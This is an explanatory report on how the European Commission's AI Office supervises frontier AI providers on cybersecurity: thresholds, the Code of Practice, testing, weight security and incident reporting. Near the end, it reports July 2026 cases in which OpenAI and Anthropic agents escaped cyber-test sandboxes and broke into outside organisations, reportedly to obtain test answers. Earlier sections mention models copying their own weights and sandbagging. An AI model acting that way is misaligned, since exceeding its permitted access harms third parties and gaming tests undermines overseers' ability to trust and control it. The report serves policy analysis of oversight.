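# How the European Commission oversees frontier AI providers on cybersecurity, and where its powers end

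## The Commission, its AI Office and the two sides of AI cybersecurity

The European Commission is the executive body of the European Union. It proposes EU laws, which the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the 27 member states) then adopt. In a few fields, the best known being competition law, it also enforces the law itself against individual companies. Artificial intelligence became one of those fields on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, against the companies that build the most capable AI models. Most of these companies are based outside the EU, but Article 2 of the Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that company is. The article appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up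 copy of the Act as it has stood since July 2026.

Cybersecurity became a top priority in this work in 2026 because the models got better at it so quickly. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research by the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, showing that in controlled tests the most advanced models complete increasingly long cybersecurity tasks without human help. The length of task they can handle has been doubling over months rather than years, and the pace may be rising. If it doubled every six months, for example, it would grow sixteenfold in two years, the time between the AI Act's entry into force and its enforcement.

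### Protecting the model and protecting everyone else

Cybersecurity here covers both how well a company protects its model and what the model can do to other people's computers.

Model security mostly means protecting the weights, the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, free of the developer's filters and monitoring, and the developer cannot cut them off. An outside hacker or an employee could steal the weights, or tamper with the model without taking it. A newer worry is escape, where a model under test breaks out of its closed environment and reaches systems it was not meant to access. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges the developers of the most capable models to give the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". According to the European Commission's *General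 FAQ* on these rules, the aim is to prevent theft, misuse and the wider consequences of malfunction.

Cyber capability is a model's ability to find flaws in software and to attack or defend computer systems. Article 55 covers it only as part of a broader duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly the risks of large-scale harm that come with the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a notice of 3 August, lists cyber offence among those risks, along with chemical and biological incidents, harmful manipulation and loss of control. So a company may lawfully build a model that is very good at finding software flaws, but it has to deal with the resulting risk. This is difficult because defenders need the same skill as attackers to find the flaws they repair.

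The two questions can have different answers for the same model. A company might guard its weights perfectly and still sell subscriptions to a model that writes working attacks. Another might publish its weights for anyone to download. Theft then hardly matters, but the model's capability becomes harder to manage because nobody can recall the copies. (The AI Act exempts openly released models from some paperwork, but not if they carry systemic risk.) The two problems also make each other worse. The better a model is at attacking, the more a thief gains by stealing it, and a model that escapes from a test may do so by using its cyber capability against its developer's defences.

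Model security and cyber capability also call for different evidence. An inspector judging model security wants access logs, rules for staff and a look at the data centre, while one judging cyber capability wants the model itself, preferably with its safeguards off. The inspector can learn a lot about model security from documents alone, but much less about cyber capability.

### The Commission and the bodies around it

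Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the chapter on general-purpose models (Springlex, *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*). National authorities may ask the Commission to use that power but cannot use it themselves. The article also requires the Commission to entrust the work to its AI Office.

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. The Commission's decision establishing the Office placed it inside the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, the department for digital policy, and made it subject to that department's annual plan. The AI Act defines every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. In law the two are therefore a single regulator, which also negotiates trade deals and runs industrial policy. It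 lacks the formal independence that EU law requires of, for example, data protection authorities. The Office's staff of about 125 promote AI in Europe as well as policing it. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, including "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance" but also "Excellence in AI and Robotics" and "AI for Societal Good".

Three other bodies matter for cybersecurity, and none of them can give an order to an AI company under this chapter.

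The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts. The Commission announced their appointment on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. They advise the AI Office on how to classify and test models, and they can send it a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, but the Commission decides what happens next. The Commission's page about the Panel lists "cyber offence risks" and "provider cybersecurity" as separate fields of expertise, which matches the division between capability and model security. The Panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss of control, self-improving AI and model monitoring.

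The AI Board brings together representatives of all the member states. It coordinates the national authorities and advises on how to apply the Act.

ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, has a permanent place in the Advisory Forum, which collects views from industry, academia and civil society. Under the Action Plan, it also publishes guidance on defending against AI-powered attacks and helps the Commission organise access to models and a platform for trying them out. ENISA does not supervise the cybersecurity of AI models, because Article 88 leaves that to the Commission alone.

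### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the Act that a model is a component, which becomes a system when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. A chatbot, for example, is a system built on a language model. The duties on model security and systemic risk apply to the model and fall on its "provider", the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Since July 2026 the AI Office has also been, with some exceptions, the only supervisor of systems that a provider builds on its own model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law that officials call the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this change.

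A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. Because generality is hard to measure, the Commission's guidelines add a rule of thumb. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission accepts that this rule can wrongly include some models and exclude others.

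The heavier duties apply only to what the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (systemic-risk models for short). A model can become one in two ways under Article 51.

A model usually qualifies by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) for each fragment of text. Training a model of one billion parameters on 17 trillion fragments would therefore take just over 10^23 operations, and training a model of 100 billion parameters on the same text would take just over 10^25. Using 2024 figures from the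 research group Epoch AI, the European Commission has estimated that a training run at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions of euros. The leading companies now spend far more than that, so their new models easily exceed the threshold.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, carries no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. If the Commission accepts it, the duties stop applying when it informs the provider.

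The other way is designation by the Commission. It can decide, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel, that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The criteria include test results, the number of users, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models. The amending law changes Articles 50 and 56 but nothing between them, so these rules remain the same.

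The test fits cybersecurity only roughly. Training computation measures a model's size but does not directly measure its skill at breaking into computers, so a smaller model that is unusually good at this stays outside the heavier duties until the Commission notices and designates it. A tool that could only find software flaws would probably not count as a general-purpose model, however dangerous it was, because it lacks generality. Models are also measured against the best of the day. If a model that was at the frontier a year ago has fallen well behind, its provider could argue that it no longer has high-impact capabilities, even though a hospital with unpatched software is no safer from it than before.

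The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises a report by the news service MLex that an internal Commission note included a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, but not work on the criteria for systemic risk. The threshold in the Act was still 10^25 at the end of July 2026. Work on the criteria looks more useful for cyber capability, since the Commission would need them to deal with a small but dangerous model.

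### When the duties and the powers began

The Act came into operation in stages, and providers had their duties a year before the Commission could enforce them.

| Date | What it means for providers of general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin, including those on model security and systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
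| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

During the year without enforcement, the AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. Most of the relevant companies had signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 that sets out ways to meet the duties. The Commission could not yet investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines, as Soares (2026) reported on the eve of the change in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission now has these powers but does not seem in a hurry to use them. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials describe the dialogues as their "first tool of choice" and keep the powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough.

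The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the Omnibus was still a proposal, pointed out that the delay would not directly affect the enforcement powers over these models.

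The last date in the table gives older models two extra years, but nearly all the models that worry cybersecurity officials in 2026 are newer than August 2025.

### Access to check and access to defend

A regulator needs access to a model to check whether its provider is obeying the law. Defenders, such as hospitals, electricity grid operators and national cybersecurity agencies, need access so they can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before an attacker with a similar model finds them. Regulators and defenders may want access to the same model at the same time, but their legal positions have very little in common.

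The Commission may demand information about a model and access to it for an evaluation, and it may fine a provider that refuses. Articles 53 and 55 require providers to document, test, report and protect, but not to supply their models. A hospital or member state that wants to use a withheld model for cyber defence can only ask the provider, because these articles give it no right to use the model and give the Commission no power to demand access on its behalf.

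Some providers now give access to their strongest models for cybersecurity only to organisations they choose, a practice known as structured access. In the Action Plan, the European Commission accepts that safety may justify this, but complains that the criteria are often opaque and that the decisions are often made outside Europe. In response, it planned to draw up a "Blueprint" for structured access by the end of 2026, together with ENISA. The Blueprint is a guidance document and, according to the Commission, creates no new obligations for providers. It is to include a plan for what to do if a provider or a foreign government cuts off European users.

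The Act gives the Commission little room to demand a model as a regulator and then let defenders use it. The Commission must keep confidential what providers submit under their duties, including trade secrets, and its power to evaluate models exists for supervision. The Action Plan also keeps the two purposes apart. It foresees an EU evaluation capacity in 2027 to assess models' risks and safeguards, and a separate testing platform by the end of 2026 where public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure can try models out on defensive work. Users must bring their own access keys, so the platform gives them a safe place to test a model only if they have already obtained access to it elsewhere.

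The two purposes can conflict. The Code of Practice gives staged access as an example of a safety measure, so a provider that keeps a powerful model from most of the world may be doing what the regulator wants while leaving European defenders without it. The Commission's most drastic power is to restrict a model in the EU or have it withdrawn from the market, which doesn't help those defenders if the provider has already kept the model out of Europe.

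## What the law requires providers to do about cybersecurity

Article 55(1) of the AI Act sets out the main requirements for systemic-risk models in four points. One of them, the duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, applies only after such an incident occurs. The other three apply to every systemic-risk model, and the text in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy is short and general.

Under point (a), providers must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully, for example by tricking it into writing an attack it has been trained to refuse. The Act does not specify a protocol, and the Commission has conceded that outside evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods.

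Point (b) obliges providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. These risks may come from developing the model, releasing it or using it, so a provider must consider hacking before release. But the Act doesn't set a level at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

Point (d) requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, meaning the data centres and machines that hold it. The article doesn't specify which attackers the protection must withstand or which measures providers must take. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, extends the protection to the model's entire lifecycle, which the Commission counts from the start of the main training run. Starting this early makes sense because a thief can copy the weights long before release, but the Act's exemption for research and testing before release complicates applying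 the requirement in the early stages.

### Notifying the Commission before the model exists

To see how these duties work in practice, suppose a company plans to train a model called Kestrel with 4 × 10^26 operations, forty times the threshold for systemic risk. Kestrel will turn out to be very good at hacking, but nobody knows that yet.

The two-week period for notifying the Commission under Article 52 can start before training does. A company has to reserve chips and money for a large training run, so the Commission expects it to estimate the computation before the run begins. If Kestrel's developer settles its plans on 1 February 2027, it must notify the Commission by 15 February. The notification must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used to make it. It doesn't have to cover cyber capability, which the company could only guess at before training.

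The Commission views safeguards, such as Kestrel's filters for blocking hacking requests, as a way of dealing with systemic risk, so it does not accept them as evidence that the model carries none. If the company fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and may fine the company.

### From "adequate" to a list of steps

Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice. According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society and elsewhere. The part on cybersecurity, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), sets out ten commitments for providers of systemic-risk models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU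 expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

The Code is voluntary, and following it does not guarantee that a provider meets its legal duties. The Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. By contrast, if providers followed a European harmonised standard (a technical standard written at the European Commission's request), the law would presume that they comply with the duties the standard covers. The Code still matters in practice because the Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to it.

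A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it handles systemic risk across its models. The Framework defines levels of risk and the safeguards required at each level. It also includes an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far, and states whether outsiders, including governments, influence release decisions. The company must finalise the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a document might look like for a hypothetical developer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based it mainly on the Code.

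The Framework must also name who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. One way to satisfy this part of the Code is to have at least one executive who monitors the risks and does not run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis from October, offers a checklist for dividing these jobs. For a model like Kestrel, this separation could matter as much as any technical measure, because the head of product has a reason to want the model released.

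### Finding out how well a model can hack

A signatory may decide whether many of the risks on the Code's longer list apply to its model, but it must always assess four. One is "cyber offence", which means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. A model can add to this risk by letting less skilled people carry out such attacks or making skilled attackers more effective. The Code's examples include finding software flaws automatically, writing code to exploit them and scaling up an attack.

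For cyber offence, the provider must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. Kestrel's developer might choose these three:

1. The model helps a beginner carry out a known attack.
2. It finds unknown flaws in common software and writes working attacks.
3. It breaks into a well-defended network from start to finish without human help.

The company then tests the model to see where it falls. Testers have to try hard, because a weak attempt makes a model look safer than it is. The Code requires them to be at least as good at getting the most out of the model as the attackers they are worried about, and to give it the tools it would have in real use. They should also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, since a test of the public version may measure only how often the model refuses. They must also guard against sandbagging,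 where the model deliberately underperforms. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most of these evaluations.

Company staff can't do all of this alone. Under Appendix 3.5, qualified outside evaluators with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider must test the model too. There are two exceptions:

- **No evaluator available.** The provider searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.
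- **A similar or safer model.** The new model scores no higher than a reference model on relevant tests, and the provider knows of no difference that would materially raise the risk.

The second exception spares companies from repeating expensive tests on minor models. A model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference model even if it never went through the Code's full assessment, as long as the provider knows it well enough and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Kestrel wouldn't qualify for the exception because it is much better at hacking than anything its developer has released.

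Qualified evaluators may be hard to find in Europe. The European Commission notes in its Action Plan that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. It promises to propose criteria for evaluators under the Code. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop that the AI Office had already held on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

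Suppose the tests show that Kestrel has reached the second tier, and that the outside evaluators get past its refusals within a few days. The company must decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for things the tests may have missed. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not proceed as planned. It has to add safeguards, restrict the release or cancel it, and then assess the risk again.

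Here the company might use staged access under Measure 5.1. It would open Kestrel only to security firms and software makers it has vetted, monitor how they use it and widen access later if no problems arise. This may well make the risk acceptable under the company's own criteria. The Code does not specify which organisations should get access first or whether any should be European. The Commission's planned Blueprint is meant to offer guidance on that.

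After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. With Kestrel, access to the second version is itself a security risk, because an attacker could target any outsider who has it. To limit this risk, the Code lets the provider choose fewer evaluators and stricter security for that version.

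### Protecting the weights

For model security, a signatory first writes a Security Goal, which names the attackers that its defences should stop. The signatory chooses the goal, but the Code requires it to include at least outside attackers who don't work for a state. Samwald and colleagues describe these attackers as a group with roughly the capability of ten experienced professionals, working for several months with up to €1 million and major existing attack infrastructure, but with no access to the company at the start.

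The goal must also cover insiders, including disgruntled employees and industrial spies. AI models count as insiders too, since a model might try to copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage another model's training.

The Code's most serious omission is foreign intelligence services. It requires protection against "other expected threat actors", but each provider must work out who they are from what its models can do now and may soon be able to do. Kestrel can find unknown flaws in common software, so its developer would struggle to argue that no government would want it. But a company that did argue this could still meet the minimum by planning only for criminals with a million euros.

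Appendix 4 of the Code then lists security measures, each with an objective. The ones that bear most directly on theft and escape are:

| Objective | Measures |
|---|---|
| Know where the weights are | A secure register of every device and location that stores them |
| Make stolen files useless | Encryption in storage and transit, with keys on a dedicated security chip |
| Limit who can reach them | Multi-factor authentication, with a review of access rights at least every six months |
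| Slow down copying | Limits on how much data can leave through interfaces to the weights |
| Reduce the insider threat | Background checks, staff training and as few people as possible with direct access |
| Stop a model from escaping | Sandboxes that isolate the model and the code it runs |
| Check that the defences work | Simulated attacks, intrusion detection and a team that responds to alerts |

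The limit on outgoing data gives the security team time to notice a theft, because weights are so large. A trillion parameters at one byte each fill a terabyte, which a thief would need more than eleven days to copy at one megabyte per second.

A provider may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it has to justify the change to the AI Office. It may also phase in the measures as the model becomes more capable. Some measures are less strict than they appear. For example, the Code calls for regular outside security reviews only if the provider's own expertise is inadequate, which the provider is the first to judge. A provider may therefore need outsiders to test its model's hacking ability but not to review the security of the model's weights.

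The Code exempts a model from all these security commitments if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that is already free. The Code doesn't explain how to compare two models with different strengths, such as one that is weaker overall but better at hacking. The European Commission expects openly available models to keep narrowing the gap with the frontier, which would extend the exemption to steadily more capable models.

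I think the exemption is reasonable for theft but not for tampering. If a saboteur secretly alters a model that thousands of companies use, being able to download a better one for free does little to protect them. Article 55 contains no such exemption, so the Commission could still ask whether an exempt model is adequately protected.

### The Model Report

Before release, the company compiles all this in a Model Report for the AI Office. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. The report includes all the test results needed to understand the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can examine some of the evidence themselves. It also describes the Security Goal, the security measures and how they meet that goal, and the company's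 plans for developing the model over the next six months.

Under Measure 7.4, the company must attach any available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. It must also explain whether and how the evaluators' work influenced its decision to proceed, though it doesn't have to endorse the reports' findings. If Kestrel's evaluators got past its safeguards in a few days, the AI Office should therefore find out.

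The company must submit the report by the day it places the model on the EU market. It can submit the full version up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must include the reasons for going ahead and any major changes in the overall risk picture, but not the detailed test results or the description of the security measures. People could therefore be using Kestrel for up to three weeks while the AI Office has the company's conclusion but little of the evidence for it.

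These are Kestrel's dates if the company uses all the time the rules allow:

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 February | The company settles on a training run above the threshold |
| 15 February | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 15 March | Last day to finalise the Framework |
| 22 March | Last day to give the Framework to the AI Office |
| 4 August | Latest start for 20 business days of testing |
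| 1 September | Release to vetted users in the EU; Model Report due |
| 22 September | Last day for the full report after a permitted delay |

The company must keep the report up to date. If it deliberately changes Kestrel in a way that materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, for instance by giving the model new tools, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. While Kestrel is among the company's most capable models on the market, the company must generally send the AI Office an update at least every six months.

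Two limits matter especially for cybersecurity. A company may redact the report where its own country's national security laws require it, and a government might well require secrecy about a model's hacking ability. The deadline also depends on the company placing the model on the EU market. It would not apply if the company supplied Kestrel only to organisations outside the EU and kept it out of products sold in the EU.

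### Who signed and what the others must show

In August 2025, Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signatories. By September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was shorter, with 21 companies that had signed the whole Code:

- **Large US technology companies:** Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and ServiceNow.
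- **Other well-known model developers:** Aleph Alpha, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Mistral AI and OpenAI.
- **The rest:** AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER.

Many of these companies probably have no systemic-risk model, so the security chapter matters to only some of them. Two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI, one of these companies, had publicly outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency fits the Code.

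xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It is therefore in the same position as the full signatories on cybersecurity, but it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta announced before the first list of signatories came out that it would not sign, and it was still not on the list in September 2026. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list either.

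A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. It has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Commission expects the company to report the measures it has taken and explain why they are enough, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. It also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. Non-signatories send their reports through the same secure channel as signatories, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

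A non-signatory gains some freedom over timing. The Act's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission applies to signatories and non-signatories, but the deadlines for the Framework and the Model Report are only in the Code. If Meta released a model like Kestrel, the AI Office might have no detailed account of the model's hacking ability on the day of release unless it had asked for one. A signatory could gain the same freedom by withdrawing its signature, which it can do at any time.

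The European Commission was lenient with signatories for the first year and gave the security measures as an example of commitments that might take time to carry out. It said this leniency would end when its enforcement powers began.

### Can providers set their own limits?

The Code can be criticized for letting companies decide how much risk is too much. Suppose two companies have models as good at hacking as Kestrel. One treats the ability to find unknown flaws as a reason to keep a model from the public. The other draws the line at breaking into a well-defended network without human help, so it releases its model to everyone. Both have measurable tiers, including one they haven't reached, and a written justification, so both could meet the Code's formal requirements.

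Companies also have a reason to choose loose limits. A signatory must regularly check whether it has followed its own Framework, and strict limits are harder to follow. The signatory may also rewrite its tiers as a new model approaches them, as long as it records how and why.

Defenders of the Code can answer that the company's choice isn't final. Because "adequate" is a word in a binding law, the Commission can conclude that a Framework or Security Goal falls short of it, demand changes and impose a fine. If the company disagrees, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges. The AI Office also receives every signatory's unredacted Framework, so it can compare the two companies above and ask the second why its limit is so much higher. There is also a good reason not to write fixed limits into the rules, since cyber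 capability is growing so fast that a test chosen in 2025 could be useless by 2027.

I find this answer convincing for model security. The Code specifies the minimum attacker that providers must defend against and lists concrete measures, so an inspector who finds unencrypted weights has a clear case. The answer is much weaker for cyber capability, because neither the Act nor the Code sets a limit on how much a model may help with hacking. The AI Office would have to show that a provider's reasoned judgement was wrong, while the provider holds most of the evidence and knows the model best.

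The AI Office also receives the Framework only after the company has finalised it, and the Code contains no step at which officials accept or reject it. If the Commission objects to a limit in the Framework, it has to challenge that limit afterwards under the Act, possibly when the model is already in use.

### No approval before release

This process doesn't require providers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model. A provider must notify the Commission, test the model, assess the risk and deliver its report, but it doesn't need to wait for an answer. The Commission's decision on whether a model counts as a systemic-risk model determines which duties apply, not whether the company may sell it.

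Providers are responsible for evaluating their advanced models and assessing mitigation measures before the models reach the EU market, with help from outside evaluators they choose. Official statements can give a different impression, as when Virkkunen said in July 2026 that these models "must be evaluated, and mitigation measures carefully assessed" (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). The evaluation centre that the European Commission wants to have running in 2027 won't change who is responsible. The Commission specifies that the centre will not be a "conformity assessment body", the kind of organisation that certifies products against legal requirements.

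The AI Office encourages companies to talk to it informally while they are still training a model, and a company may well postpone a launch if the Office raises serious doubts. But if Kestrel's developer disagreed with those doubts, it could still release the model on 1 September without the Commission's permission. It would then risk a fine and an order to restrict or withdraw the model.

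## Incident reports and the reach of the law into internal tests

Because providers need no approval before release, the AI Office often depends on them to tell it when something has gone wrong. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and document serious incidents and to report the relevant information to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, they must also inform national authorities.

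In 2026, models from several companies broke out of tests and got into other organisations' computers. These incidents showed that the duty to report is less clear than it looks. The Act's definition of a serious incident fits hacking badly, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all to a model that its developer is still testing. As late as 30 November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) said that companies were deciding for themselves how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

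### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

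The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Suppose a model breaks into a software company's servers and copies some confidential files, but nobody is hurt. A software company probably isn't critical infrastructure, and even an attack on a power grid has to cause a disruption that is both serious and irreversible, so a blackout that engineers fix by the evening might not count. It is also hard to argue that copying files seriously harms property, because the originals remain intact. The best remaining argument is that the incident infringed fundamental rights, which include the protection of personal data, so whether the provider has to report it could depend on whether the copied files contain personal data.

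Stolen weights are also an awkward case. Copying them is about the worst possible breach of model security, but it harms only the provider until somebody uses the copy. The theft could count as serious harm to the provider's property, though that would be an odd basis for a duty meant to protect the public.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the definition of a serious incident at length, but it is for providers of high-risk systems and expressly excludes reports under Article 55(1)(c). Providers of high-risk systems report to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred, normally within 15 days, according to the law firm Freshfields. Because the definition is the same, the draft is still a reasonable guide to how the Commission reads it. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the Commission considers an indirect causal link sufficient,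 as when an AI system's wrong medical analysis harms a patient only after a doctor has acted on it. By the same reasoning, a model that stole passwords would be linked to the damage a criminal later did with them, though the theft would not count as a serious incident without such damage.

This leaves out near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a wider working definition that includes events that could have caused harm but didn't, and notes that there was no generally agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The difference is large for cybersecurity, because a model's escape from a test environment shows that the environment isn't secure, even if the model does nothing harmful.

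### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as a category of its own. The category includes cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights, even if the model itself does the copying. The Code also turns "without undue delay" into a number of days:

| What the model was involved in | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
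| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model contributed to the incident. Until the incident is resolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution, according to a comparison of reporting rules by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risks.

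On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes it as a way for providers to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c), and says its fields follow the Code. In the initial report the provider gives the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. The provider also describes its response and recommends actions for the authorities. Later reports add the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, and related patterns from the provider's monitoring, such as near misses. The AI Office therefore learns of near misses only as background to an incident that the provider already has to report.

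A provider that lacks some of this information should record the gap and report what it knows, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The firm adds that filing a report is not an admission.

However, a voluntary code can't change the Act's definition of "serious incident". A signatory that didn't report a cyberattack for three weeks would break the Code, but the Commission would have to show a breach of Article 55 to fine it. The Commission could argue that the Code's list is a sensible reading of the definition. A company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, could reply that the Act lists which outcomes make an incident serious, and a cybersecurity breach isn't among them.

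### The escapes of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent (a program in which a model acts by itself) had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. For the test, it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The agents left that environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems, apparently to get the answers to the test. No human seems to have told them to do so. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released.

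Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during cybersecurity tests. The company had reviewed its records in the days after OpenAI's announcement, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

Both companies told the Commission before they told the public. On 31 July, a Commission official said that the two providers had informed the Commission "bilaterally" and would send more information, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The official left open whether the Commission would follow up more formally. The AI Office later did so, sending the companies requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

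These briefings don't settle whether the companies had to report. A company may inform a regulator because the law requires it, as a precaution, or because the news is about to come out. On 31 July, the official spoke of being informed but did not mention receiving serious-incident reports under Article 55. If the Code required OpenAI to report, and OpenAI first learned of its models' role on 16 July, the five-day deadline fell on 21 July, the day it disclosed the incident publicly.

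American law required less of the companies. California, New York and Illinois oblige developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet their threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. On paper, the EU's five-day category is much easier to meet because it requires neither injury nor deception.

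### Did the companies have to report?

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, and breaking into outside organisations looks like the kind of breach that the Code gives them five days to report. It is harder to say whether the Act applies to what happened in their tests.

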